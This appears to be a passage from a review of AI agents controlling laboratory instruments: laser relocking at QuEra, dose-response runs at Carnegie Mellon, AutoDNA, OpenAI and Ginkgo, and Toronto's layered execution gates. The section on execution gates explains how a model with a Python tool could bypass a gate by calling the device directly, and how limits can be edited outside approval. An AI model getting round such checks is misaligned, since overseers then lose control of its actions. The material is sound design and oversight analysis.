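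*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, tests the procedure in simulation before the robots receive it. The system connects a liquid handler, a robotic arm and machines that seal and unseal plates. A model plans the experiment in structured English, then translates the plan into robot commands. These commands run in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory that tests for physical and sequencing errors. If it finds one, the model receives the error and revises the commands.

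For the planning stage, Hsu and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt. A constrained prompt states the volumes, the layout of the wells and the format of each step. An open-ended prompt states only the aim, so the model must decide the rest. They also compared a single model that does all the planning in one pass with a team of four agents, where one searches the web for a published procedure, one turns it into a plan, one criticises the plan and one corrects it. Each combination had up to three rounds of revision.

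The single model did reasonably well on PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, because PCR has few steps and their order is largely fixed. The team of agents was more reliable on Cell Painting, which stains cells with several dyes and depends much more on timing and order. For PCR, GPT-5 with a constrained prompt and four agents produced a fully correct plan without any corrections, and an experimental biologist confirmed it.

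Hsu and colleagues then used this plan as the reference for scoring all the others, which favors plans that resemble it. AutoLabs had a similar problem. In its third experiment, the agreement between the model's order of steps and the expert's was only 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the team rewrote the reference in an equally valid order, the figure rose to 0.93. Some apparent errors in such tests may therefore be different but sound procedures.

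AutoLabs uses ordinary code for translation, while Hsu and colleagues argue that simple rules are often insufficient. With several robots, for example, "seal the plate" means fetching the plate, carrying it to the sealer and sealing it, and some machines have to open first and close afterwards. Both teams may be right about their own equipment, since AutoLabs writes for a single workstation.

If the model leaves out the command to open a machine, every command in its list is still valid, but the arm will try to put a plate into a closed device. Checking the syntax or each command on its own would miss this error. Hsu and colleagues point to earlier systems in which simulators caught errors in the code but the robots still failed physically. A digital twin can catch the closed door because it tracks where everything is. It is less likely to catch a wrong volume, because the pipette makes the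 same movements whether it carries 2 microlitres or 20. The team ran the PCR procedure on the real robots but tested Cell Painting, the harder workflow, only by computation.

### QuEra: from experiments on a laser to a fixed script

AutoLabs and PRISM start from written instructions. A model can also experiment on the equipment first and put what it learns into a program, as Claude did in the laser alignment that Anthropic describes. With the finished script, the model doesn't have to reason at every step, which is too slow for some devices. But the script is based on how the adjustments changed the camera picture while Claude was exploring. If someone later moves the camera, the same adjustment may appear to move the beam by a different amount.

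QuEra, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, used this method on a much harder problem. Its lasers must stay at an exact frequency to control the atoms. Feedback circuits hold, or "lock", them at that frequency, but a vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that the laser can then settle at a neighbouring frequency, where it is stable and appears to be locked. To recover, someone has to turn a coarse control far enough to push the laser away from the wrong frequency, ease off in time to catch the right one, and compare the result with an absolute wavelength reference. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and in the past it sometimes meant driving to the laboratory at night.

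A team of four specialists had already written a recovery script by hand. It followed the steps a person takes at the bench, in a fixed order. The script succeeded 58 percent of the time, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the consultancy noze.

QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a dedicated testbed, connected through the Model Hardware Standard. According to noze, four instances of Claude shared the work: one proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the live laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. They went through hundreds of rounds overnight, although some experiments stalled because Claude was waiting for a person's approval. During this phase Claude was an action selector. It mainly changed the script by replacing the fixed sequence with a decision tree. The new script reads the instruments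 first, and if the frequency has barely moved, it adjusts only one or two controls.

The final test ran the script without the model. QuEra's team caused seven kinds of disturbance, a hundred times each, and gave the script no information about which one had occurred. A trial counted as a success only if the signal confirmed a lock and the wavelength matched the target.

| Who or what restores the lock | Success rate | Time |
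|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Not given | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Earlier hand-written script | About 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Script written by Claude | 695 of 700 (99.3%) | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds if the wavelength had stayed the same, 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults |

QuEra attributes all five misses to a single condition of the test equipment, not to the script's logic. Each time, the script correctly reported that it had failed, and the laser was locked again before the next trial. The laser also changed frequency by itself 43 times over the weeks of the pilot because the testbed is in a working laboratory where people walk past. It recovered automatically every time.

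These are strong results, but they are QuEra's own, and the percentage depends on the test design, which gave each kind of fault a seventh of the trials. In daily use, some faults will be much more common than others. If all five misses were of one kind, the success rate for that kind would be 95 percent. The natural disturbances are closer to daily use, but with 43 recoveries out of 43, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The test used a testbed, and QuEra says that live machines come next. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* adds that the pilot covered one subsystem and does not demonstrate autonomous maintenance of an entire quantum computer.

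The improvement from 58 to 99.3 percent also doesn't show how much the language model contributed. Claude could try its ideas on a live laser hundreds of times, overnight, and QuEra says this testbed helped the pilot more than anything else. A human team or a conventional search program with the same access might also have improved the old script considerably, but QuEra doesn't describe any such comparison.

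Sources disagree about how much work went into the old script. QuEra's press release (2026) says two to three weeks, but *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a post on the elmerdata.ai blog, notes that Anthropic's announcement says several months. This disagreement doesn't affect the success rates, but it does affect any claim about how much labour Claude saved.

### The tuning trial kept the model in the loop

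QuEra also used Claude to improve the quality of the lock. Twelve settings in the feedback circuits affect each other and determine how much noise remains in the laser. A specialist normally adjusts them by eye. Claude changed the settings, measured the noise across the whole spectrum after each change and chose what to try next. The system detected and reversed any setting that broke the lock. QuEra plans to turn this workflow into a standalone tool, but it still needs the model, so the 99.3 percent for the relocking script does not measure this workflow's reliability.

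Before the tuning, the laser lost its lock 1.6 times per hour. Afterwards it stayed locked for about 19 hours, during which it would have lost lock about 30 times at the earlier rate. QuEra then compared Claude's settings with a specialist's manual tuning, using an instrument that was not used in the optimisation. The two were practically the same across the measured range, except near 220 kilohertz, where the specialist's settings had left a resonance that added noise. Claude's settings suppressed that resonance roughly a thousandfold. At a second wavelength, Claude found new settings in a single night.

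The published figures for this trial differ too. QuEra reports that the remaining frequency noise fell by a factor of five. Anthropic reports that the laser became about ten times quieter, based on an error signal that noze says fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. The two figures may well measure different quantities, as the elmerdata.ai post suggests. QuEra also reports roughly 12,500 evaluations, whereas noze reports 363 experiments over 16 hours. One experiment may include many evaluations, but neither source says so. Anyone quoting an improvement factor from this trial should therefore state what was measured.

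### Is code that people can inspect safe?

QuEra stresses that the relocking script is deterministic and fully inspectable. The team could run the same program 700 times and then install it, whereas a model that chooses each action live may act differently the next time. noze regards this pattern, in which the agent writes a script and then has no further role, as the most solid part of the early projects with the Model Hardware Standard.

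But code is inspected only if someone reads it, and that person has to understand both the program and the laser. QuEra says that writing the earlier version took a laser engineer, a software engineer, an algorithm designer and a tester. It also says that covering hundreds of unusual cases by hand would have been unreasonable. A reviewer of the finished script has to think through the same cases. The AutoLabs expert missed a stirring command even in a plain-language procedure whose reference version has 17 steps.

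QuEra's engineers reviewed every step, and Evgeny Ostroumov, the laser specialist on the project, more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. A laboratory that copies the script but has no laser specialist does not get this review. QuEra has also written down rules for such work, and its *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* compares an AI agent to a strong engineer who has just joined and still needs context before changing the code.

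The other problem is common in fixed code. A script can run into conditions that its tests didn't cover, and careful reading doesn't solve this. Claude's script covers many more failures than the hand-written one, but it can't adapt to others while it runs. If the wavelength reference drifted, the script would bring the laser to the wrong frequency, find a stable lock and a matching wavelength, and report success. A reviewer could read every line without finding a mistake, because the fault is in the instrument that the code relies on.

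It therefore helps to have protection that works even if nobody has understood the code. The Model Hardware Standard enforces limits and emergency stops at the device, whatever the script requests. Researchers at the Duke Quantum Center and QLab, who let a model write control code for trapped-ion experiments, use software to check bounds before the code runs. Such limits can prevent equipment damage, but they would not catch the drifting reference, because every command in that example is within its permitted range.

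## What changes when the model chooses each action during the run?

A model that chooses each action during the run receives the result of one action before choosing the next, so it can respond to events nobody planned for. It can also make a new mistake at any point in the run, when the samples are already on the machine. Whether a laboratory benefits depends largely on how well the model interprets the results.

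### One turn of the loop

Suppose the model again has to bring Claude-Light's green reading to 30,000, within 300 either way, in at most ten measurements. It has measured once, with G at 0.5, and the reading was 32,322. The next turn of the loop has six steps:

1. The program sends the model the history, which contains the task and every action and result so far.
2. The model interprets the history: the reading is 2,322 too high, so the LED is too bright.
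3. The model chooses an action, which is to lower G to 0.46.
4. The model requests this action with a tool call, `measure(R=0, G=0.46, B=0)`.
5. The program runs the call, or an execution gate refuses it, and the program adds the outcome to the history.
6. The model looks at the outcome and decides whether to stop or take another turn.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the history is its only information about the run. If there is a gate, it checks the action the model requests but not the interpretation in step 2, which the program may not record.

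Misinterpreting one measurement can affect every later choice. Suppose someone switches on the ceiling lights just before the second measurement, which adds 1,900 to the reading. The reading is about 31,700 instead of the predicted 29,800, so lowering G by 0.04 seems to have reduced it by only 600, a quarter of the usual effect. The room may have become brighter, or the LED may respond more weakly than expected. If the model attributes the small drop to the LED, it will calculate that G must fall by roughly another 0.115, and the third reading will be about 24,500, far below the target.

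A careful model would now reject the idea that the LED is weak, but a less careful one might conclude that the LED is unstable and use the remaining seven measurements to repeat a setting that was never the problem. A gate would allow all of these requests because they are harmless and within range.

The conventional loop handles this disturbance better. It always uses the same slope, so after the reading of 31,700 it lowers G to about 0.433 and reaches the target on the third measurement without identifying the cause. But when sunlight saturates the sensor, the conventional loop turns the LED down to zero, whereas a model with camera access might detect the open blind.

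Some evidence suggests that models hold on to wrong explanations. R&D World's *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners* describes an April 2026 preprint covering more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents carried out their workflows competently, but in 68 percent of cases they ignored evidence they had already gathered, and they rarely revised a conclusion when the data contradicted it. The 68 percent figure pools all eight domains, so the rate for a particular laboratory task could be quite different.

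The best-known early system of this kind is Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2023. According to Panapitiya and colleagues, its GPT-4 "Planner" broke a synthesis goal into parts, looked up the hardware documentation and sent commands to liquid handlers and remote laboratories. Coscientist worked on six tasks, including optimising palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, a common way of joining two carbon-based molecules.

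### Carnegie Mellon: a poor curve and a fresh plate

A team at Carnegie Mellon University used the Model Hardware Standard to automate dose-response experiments, which measure how strongly a substance acts at different concentrations. A liquid handler prepares the concentrations by serial dilution. It moves some liquid from one well of a plate to the next, mixes it with a diluting liquid and repeats this along the row, so each well holds a weaker solution than the one before. The team demonstrated this with a coloured dye in place of a drug.

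The equipment consisted of a CyBio FeliX liquid handler, a Varioskan LUX plate reader, a Spinnaker robotic arm and several cameras, on three computers with incompatible interfaces. According to noze, the arm is controlled by a scheduler that watches a folder for job files, the liquid handler accepts only an older kind of Windows scripting, and the plate reader has no programming interface, so its driver had to operate its on-screen windows. The drivers and coordinating software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor installation. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*.

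Before the experiment, the team created six faults on purpose:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a plate reader that was busy
- a disconnected camera
- a device that did not respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved. Digital Trends credits the standard with this, so the test is better evidence about the software around the model than about the model's judgement. noze calls it the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the early projects, but also a small sample. All six faults concerned the equipment, so the test did not cover what the agent does when every machine works and the result is still unusable, as happened next.

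The agent ran the dilution with a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre (µg/mL). At the high end the readings saturated, so they stopped rising in step with the concentration. The fitted curve's R², the share of the variation in the readings that the curve accounts for, was below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The agent rejected the curve, discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration to 100 µg/mL and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. It accepted the second curve, which fit strongly. The team reports no human input at any point. Overall, the experiments ran about three times faster than before.

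### Three powers in one decision

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* separates the decision to rerun an experiment into three powers: judging whether the data are good enough, spending material, and changing the experiment's design. A laboratory can grant the model any of these without the others.

Judging the data means deciding that the first curve isn't good enough. Ordinary code could do part of this by calculating R² and comparing it with 0.9. Working out why the fit is poor is harder, because saturation and a pipetting error would both lower R². The cause matters because lowering the top concentration would fix saturation but not a pipetting error.

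The agent used up material when it discarded one plate and switched to another. With dye, this loss is minor. If the plate had held the last of a patient's sample, discarding it would have ended the study, even if the agent was right about the curve.

Lowering the top concentration changed the design, so the accepted curve contains no measurements between 100 and 200 µg/mL. This hardly matters for a dye, but some drugs behave differently at high doses, which could also produce a poor fit. An agent that narrows the range after every poor fit could then remove the high-dose behavior, the most interesting part of the result, and report an excellent R².

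If each well had held half the concentration of the one before, the second plate would have repeated every concentration on the first except the highest, and added one lower concentration. An agent allowed to judge data but not to run another plate might have marked the 200 µg/mL well as saturated, fitted the curve to the rest and kept the first plate. Leaving out a point after seeing the result can make a bad experiment look good. But it uses no new material, and someone can easily reverse it later if the original readings are still in the event log.

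The Carnegie Mellon agent acted within its instructions, since the team had designed the workflow so that the agent would evaluate the curve and decide whether to adjust the range. According to the blog post, an expert would probably have made the same choice, but the published account leaves out which settings the agent could vary, how much material it could use and when it would have had to ask someone. The trial therefore shows that an agent can sensibly correct a familiar problem, but not how the same agent would behave with a scarce sample or an unfamiliar curve.

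At the University of Washington, Zihao Song connected an agent to a qPCR machine, which copies a target piece of DNA through repeated heating and cooling and measures the amount as it grows. According to Anthropic's summary, the agent watches the curves and halts the procedure at the right moment. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives a longer account, in which the agent recognises the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agrees, the agent ends the reaction and cools the samples to 4 °C. The agent does the tedious watching, as at Carnegie Mellon, but the researcher decides what happens to the sample.

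### Genentech: more bubbles with every attempt

Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech tested the standard on the BCA assay, a routine measurement of the total protein in a sample. The assay needs a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work in sequence. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common protein. The protein solution is much harder to pipette cleanly than water. The researchers judged the result by how closely it matched an expert's transfer on the same plate.

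Claude chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. Genentech's automation experts considered both values reasonable for their equipment, although the error was about eleven times larger for the protein (0.181 against 0.016). Claude also recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect a liquid.

Claude did worse with bubbles, which form easily in viscous solutions. They distort the volume the pipette takes up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and spoil the optical reading at the end. When bubbles caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. It kept retrying until the researchers stepped in, explained that the cause was physical and advised it to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run,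 and the lesson became part of a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids.

An error code records what the equipment detected, and several causes can produce the same code. If a liquid handler can't find the surface of a liquid, the well may be empty, the tip may be missing or foam may be in the way. The remedies are to refill the well, pick up a tip or let the foam settle. The code alone doesn't give a model enough information to choose the right one.

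Retrying is a reasonable default in ordinary software, where a failed request usually changes nothing. In a laboratory, the attempt can change the sample. Trying again to pick up a tip probably does no harm, which may be why Claude handled those errors successfully. But retrying in a foaming well makes the original problem worse, and the next error code looks like further evidence that the settings are wrong. This is the same problem as with the weak LED, except that here the model's own actions keep producing the misleading data.

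noze concludes that Claude did not know the physics of the failure. Another explanation is that it knew protein solutions foam when stirred but did not connect this with the error in front of it. The fact that one explanation was enough to correct it fits both accounts. The difference matters in practice, because a model that lacks a fact needs better instructions, while one that fails to use a fact may need better evidence, such as a picture of the well.

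During a trial of the standard by the company Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a reagent tube, so the system didn't have to infer them from an error code. The system proposed spinning the liquid in a centrifuge, a suitable remedy. Accounts differ on what happened next. According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Anthropic says the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. But Tetsuwan itself reported that the system asked a person, over Slack, to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back.

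Some physical problems produce no error. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and mixed-up samples among the reasons why biology experiments depart from their plans. In a separate Tetsuwan study of pipetting precision, with 9,143 dispenses, about a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plate. Evaporation is a well-known effect, but its size surprised the team. An agent that adjusted the pipette after each of those measurements would have been correcting for the wrong thing, and no failed command would have alerted it.

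### When one turn is a whole round of experiments

The model can choose what to do next after a whole round of experiments instead of after every command. In two of the largest projects, the model designs a round, machines carry it out, and the model uses the results to design the next one. The model therefore acts as both action selector and procedure writer, and it has far fewer chances to react than there are machine steps.

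One is AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA and RNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, first described as a preprint. *Nature* published the work in November 2026. The other is a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on producing protein without living cells, and their paper is *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. (Titer is the amount of protein per litre.)

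| | AutoDNA | OpenAI and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the model | Procedures, choice and concentration of reagents, instrument code, schedule, when to stop optimising | Mixtures to test in each round, analysis of the data, hypotheses for the next round |
| Fixed in advance | The user's goal and priorities, the available instruments and reagents | The problem, the goal of a lower cost per gram, the test protein, the limits on designs |
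| Work by people | Restocking reagents and consumables, maintaining instruments | Preparing, loading and unloading supplies; improving the DNA template and cell extract |
| Measured result | 97.7% average yield per synthesis step; a complete cycle of writing and reading data in DNA | Cost down from $698 to $422 per gram; titer up from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre |

### AutoDNA: from a request to instrument code

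AutoDNA divides the work among six agents. Four plan the chemistry: one designs procedures, one proposes improvements, one searches the literature and one tracks the reagents. The other two write the instrument code and run it. They work with "atomic services", short descriptions of what each instrument can do, which the code-writing agent extracts from the technical documentation. A thermal cycler, for instance, has one service for setting the temperature and one for starting a reaction. Without these descriptions, the agent could only write general pseudocode that no instrument could run.

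The clearest example of the loop is the synthesis of DNA with an enzyme. The enzyme adds one nucleotide, a single letter of DNA, and a chemical group on that nucleotide blocks the enzyme from adding another. A second reaction removes the block, and the cycle repeats. The user wanted a high yield and a short reaction time. In the first round, the agents compared two washing solutions and kept the better one. They then added a detergent, Tween-20, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme, the blocked nucleotides, and a cobalt salt that helps the enzyme work. These changes brought the yield above 98 percent. When the agents tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell, and they stopped.

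A later gel analysis of an eight-letter sequence gave an average yield of 97.7 percent per step. Small losses add up in this kind of synthesis. If each step succeeds independently, the share of strands with all eight additions is

```
0.977^8 = 0.83
```

or about 83 percent, and it keeps falling as the strand gets longer. Wu and colleagues call the yield comparable to earlier results that people had optimised by hand, but this is a comparison with published figures, not a contest on the same equipment. They did make a direct comparison for a simpler task, a test for a particular genetic sequence, where AutoDNA's measurements were statistically equivalent to manual ones.

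The most common error in the synthesised DNA was a missing letter, at 2.35 percent. Wu and colleagues suspect this happens because the magnetic beads used in the process clump, which they hope to fix. The agents had improved the chemistry, but this suspected physical problem remained.

AutoDNA also adapts while experiments are under way. When three users submitted requests at once, the code for one experiment needed a heater that another was already using. The agents rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler, which could do the same job, and the new schedule saved 168.8 minutes compared with running the requests one after another. This kind of decision suits a model with good descriptions of the instruments, because the conflict is visible in the software and the model doesn't have to infer a physical cause.

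The largest demonstration stored digital data in DNA and read it back. It took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, with no manual work except restocking reagents. Each step is one call to an atomic service, such as setting a temperature, so the step count measures the length of the workflow, not how often the model made a decision. The system also reused the synthesis procedure from the earlier experiments. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the version in *Nature* took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without errors, and notes that people still restock supplies and maintain the machines.

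### OpenAI and Ginkgo: six rounds, 36,000 mixtures

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins outside cells, in a mixture of DNA, cell extract, salts and energy sources. The ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5 proposed mixtures as digital files, and code checked whether each design was sound and whether the equipment could carry it out. Ginkgo's robots in Boston then ran the accepted designs and returned the measurements to GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six rounds.

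The model chose an average of about 6,000 mixtures per round, but it could learn from new results only five times before the final round. If it misread the data from one round, it could base thousands of mixtures on that mistake before the next results arrived. But a large round can include many different ideas, so a single wrong explanation need not determine all of it.

People made the most important choices before the loop began. According to Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty, quoted in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), humans chose the scientific direction, the objective and the experimental guardrails, while GPT-5 worked out the details of the designs.

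It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from those designs. The biggest jump came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and data analysis tools. The model could now read a preprint about the benchmark it was trying to beat. At the same time, Ginkgo switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract. The paper credits the jump to all of these changes together.

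The costs support the same conclusion. Reagent costs fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, a large reduction but only $34 of the $276 saved. The rest must have come from elsewhere, including the higher yield, and both the new mixtures and the better biological materials could have raised the yield. Separating their effects would require testing the new mixtures with the old template and extract.

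Michael Jewett, whose laboratory set the earlier benchmark, nevertheless called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. That article says the work took two months, while Buntz says six. In June 2026, Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. A later OpenAI project with the company Molecule.one ran more than 10,000 reactions to improve a difficult chemical coupling, and human chemists reproduced the gains at the bench.

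## How can software limit what the model is able to do?

In the OpenAI and Ginkgo project, code checked each mixture that GPT-5 proposed before a robot made it. The team could instead have told GPT-5 in its prompt to propose only mixtures the equipment can handle. Both methods give the same result as long as the model complies, but an instruction only makes an unwanted request less likely, while code can refuse it.

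### Instructions and execution gates

Suppose a laboratory wants to keep Claude-Light's green level at or below 0.6 so that the sensor doesn't saturate on bright days. It can add "never set green above 0.6" to the prompt. But the model generates each request from its whole input, of which this instruction is a small part. Late in a long run, the model may give the instruction little weight or conclude that it doesn't apply to a quick test. If the model then requests 0.8, the program sets the LED to 0.8.

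An execution gate puts the same limit in code:

```
enabled = false        (only a person can change this)
used = 0

gate(request):
    if not enabled:                     refuse "execution is off"
    if request does not fit the schema: refuse "malformed request"
    if request.G > 0.6:                 refuse "green above 0.6"
    if used >= 10:                      refuse "no measurements left"
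    used = used + 1
    accept
```

The model can still request 0.8, but the code leaves the LED unchanged and returns the reason to the model. The code also does the counting. Instructions alone are less reliable. In the AutoLabs tests, some configurations kept splitting the water into several additions even though the prompt prohibited it.

A gate only works if the model can't get around it. Claude-Light accepts ordinary web requests, so a model that also has a tool for running Python could bypass the gate and send G = 0.8 straight to the Raspberry Pi. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) calls a system "schema-described" if schemas tell the model what its tools look like but other actions remain possible, and "schema-gated" if nothing can run unless the request passes the schema. To make Claude-Light schema-gated, the laboratory would have to block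 every connection to the Pi except the one from the gate, and store the limit and the counter where the model's Python code can't change them.

### Toronto: one request and four sets of checks

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind at the University of Toronto, described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Their agent works with a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates a dissolved sample into its components, then measures how much light they absorb and the mass of their ions. They evaluated only one model, Claude Opus 5.

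The task was to find the best oxidant for turning p-toluidine into an azo dye. The agent proposed six oxidant systems in four amounts each, chemists reviewed the design, and people pipetted the reactions by hand. With four controls, this made 28 wells on one plate. After that, the agent was an action selector. It chose a well to inject into the instrument, interpreted the result and chose the next well, but it could not start a reaction.

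Suppose the agent doubts the result from well E2 and wants to inject it again. Its request goes through four stages:

1. The agent process is the ordinary code around the model, on the laboratory's server. It checks that the arguments are valid, that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, that the campaign is active and has injections left, that E2 is an approved well and not already waiting, and that the request uses the approved method.
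2. The backend manages the experiment records. It checks that the sample exists and belongs to a project the user has access to, then creates a measurement record marked "submitted" before the job joins the queue.
3. The device service runs on the computer that controls the instrument. It reserves the instrument, compares the method with its own list of approved methods, and refuses the job if the queue is full or the instrument isn't ready.
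4. The submission check reads the instrument's status straight afterwards, so that a run that fails to start shows up at once.

If any stage rejects the request, the agent gets an error message with the reason. If the run succeeds, a background program detects the finished measurement, copies the file to the agent's workspace and starts the agent's next turn.

Two computers check the method separately, so a fault in the agent process alone would not get an unapproved method onto the instrument. The reservation is a weaker safeguard because it restricts only programs that use the same reservation system. A person can work directly in the manufacturer's software without a reservation, so the device service also has to check whether the instrument is free.

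### One approval and a separate switch

Before the campaign, the researcher describes what is needed and the agent drafts the campaign limits. These cover the objective, the metric for scoring results, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the allowed wells. Code checks the method against the instrument's requirements, and then the researcher sees the limits on a card with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. If the researcher denies them, the plan remains a draft that the agent can revise. After approval, the agent can work through the campaign without asking again, and code compares every submission with the approved limits.

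A switch, separate from the approval, controls whether the agent can carry out the actions it has been approved to take. While the switch is off, the agent can fill in the form for an injection, but a person has to submit it. The researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything. A colleague who urgently needs the instrument could turn the switch off for an hour without anyone having to approve the campaign again.

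In the Duke and QLab system for trapped-ion experiments, the rules on when the agent can act without human authorisation apply to each operation, rather than to a whole campaign. This gives people finer control, but takes more of their attention if many operations need authorisation.

### What the checks refused

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main project room, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

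| Reason | Requests | Stopped by | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution switch was off | 1 | Agent process | An injection before the researcher had enabled execution |
| Campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Same call repeated | 3 | Agent process | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Agent process | Paying twice for the same well |
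| Another session had the instrument | 2 | Device service | Two submissions competing for the instrument |
| Queue full | 1 | Device service | More than 20 runs in the queue |

The agent generally responded sensibly to refusals. When the switch was off, it posted its request in the project room for the researcher. When another session had the instrument, it resubmitted the wells one at a time, and when the queue was full, it waited. Its instructions were to treat a refusal as information for correcting the request. Prompts are therefore still useful in a system with a gate, because a model that has been told the limits wastes fewer turns on requests the gate will refuse.

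Roughly one in four attempts to inject a sample was refused. The agent submitted 31 injections successfully, 11 before the campaign's approval and 20 during it, while ten refusals concerned submissions of individual wells. Across all calls, the refusal rate was under 3 percent (12 of 465), but most of those calls can't have been injections.

The software made all 12 of its refusals in the first 52 minutes. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results, and the software refused nothing. That is a good result for the agent, but it means those hours did not test whether the software could stop a disallowed request.

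The refusals were also mostly about coordination. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget, so the campaign didn't test whether the gate would stop such requests. Testing that requires provoking violations on purpose, as the Carnegie Mellon team did with its six equipment faults.

A rule can be too narrow. The check for repeated calls only stops a model that sends exactly the same request again and again. It would not have stopped Claude at Genentech, which kept retrying in a foaming well with different settings each time, but a maximum number of attempts per well would have.

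The campaign went well scientifically. The largest amount of potassium permanganate gave the most product, and the best wells of the next three oxidant systems gave only 7 to 8 percent as much. A separate analysis in the manufacturer's software also found far more product with permanganate, and three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the product to be consistent with the evidence. Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data, and the agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. Because the agent ended up measuring every well, the team tested its choice of wells separately by replaying the archived data.

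### The budget that changed outside the approval

The researcher had approved a budget of 20 injections. About 20 minutes later, they asked the agent to measure every well and raised the budget to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went into the campaign record without a new approval. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their architecture. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, which was within the original budget.

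The change did no harm, and a person wanted it. But it shows that a gate enforces whatever number is in the record, whether or not anyone approved it, so anyone who can edit the record can change the limit. A laboratory therefore has to protect the stored limits at least as carefully as the instrument. It also needs an easy way to amend them, because researchers often change their minds once results come in, and they will work around a system that doesn't allow for this.

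During the campaign, nobody used the emergency stop or the button that cancels the agent's current turn. The emergency stop should refuse all new submissions and keep the agent from waking up until a person releases the stop. It does not interrupt an injection already running. The team has also not yet tested a campaign in which an undesirable condition pauses the work until a person decides how to proceed.

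The checks establish whether a request is authorised and the instrument is available, but not whether the experiment is chemically safe. This mattered little here, because people had prepared the plate and stopped the reactions before the agent injected anything. However, Liu and colleagues next want the agent to choose the reaction conditions, which an operator or a machine would then prepare. One of the stock solutions was sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, which releases chlorine gas when mixed with acid. A request to mix the two could use registered samples, stay within the budget and pass every current check. The team suggests adding a chemical-safety agent that assesses hazards before anyone approves the campaign limits.

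### Checking the whole plan

The Toronto system checks one submission at a time. Strickland and colleagues argue that scientific work also needs a check on the whole plan, because individually valid steps may not fit together.

In one example from materials research, the first step loads a dataset, the second trains a statistical model on some of its columns, and the third uses that model to design a new material. Each call can have the right format even if the columns don't exist in the dataset, or if the model predicts a different property from the one the design step needs. On Claude-Light, a plan might record only the red readings, fit a line to the missing green readings and then use that line to choose G. A schema that checks each call separately would accept all three steps.

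A schema-gated workflow specifies what each step needs and produces. Before anything runs, code checks that the outputs of earlier steps match the inputs of later ones, that no step depends on its own result, that every setting has a value, and that all the tools are available. If something is missing, the code prompts the user for it. The user can change a single setting, and the code checks the workflow again.

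In the proposed design, the model searches a registry of approved workflows, helps the user choose one and fills in the settings, but it doesn't write workflows during a session. This is closer to a branch selector than to an action selector. It has the same weakness as other fixed code, because the model can't run an experiment that nobody has added to the registry.

Strickland and colleagues based the design on interviews with 18 experts from ten industrial research organisations, who wanted to talk freely to the system but have the resulting calculations run the same way every time. The experts came from the professional network of Intellegens, the company where most of the team works. The team also had language models score 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on each of these two qualities. Only OpenAI's tool calling in strict mode and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate scored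 at least 3.5 on both. Different models gave similar scores, but they could share the same errors, particularly if they were trained on the same product documentation.

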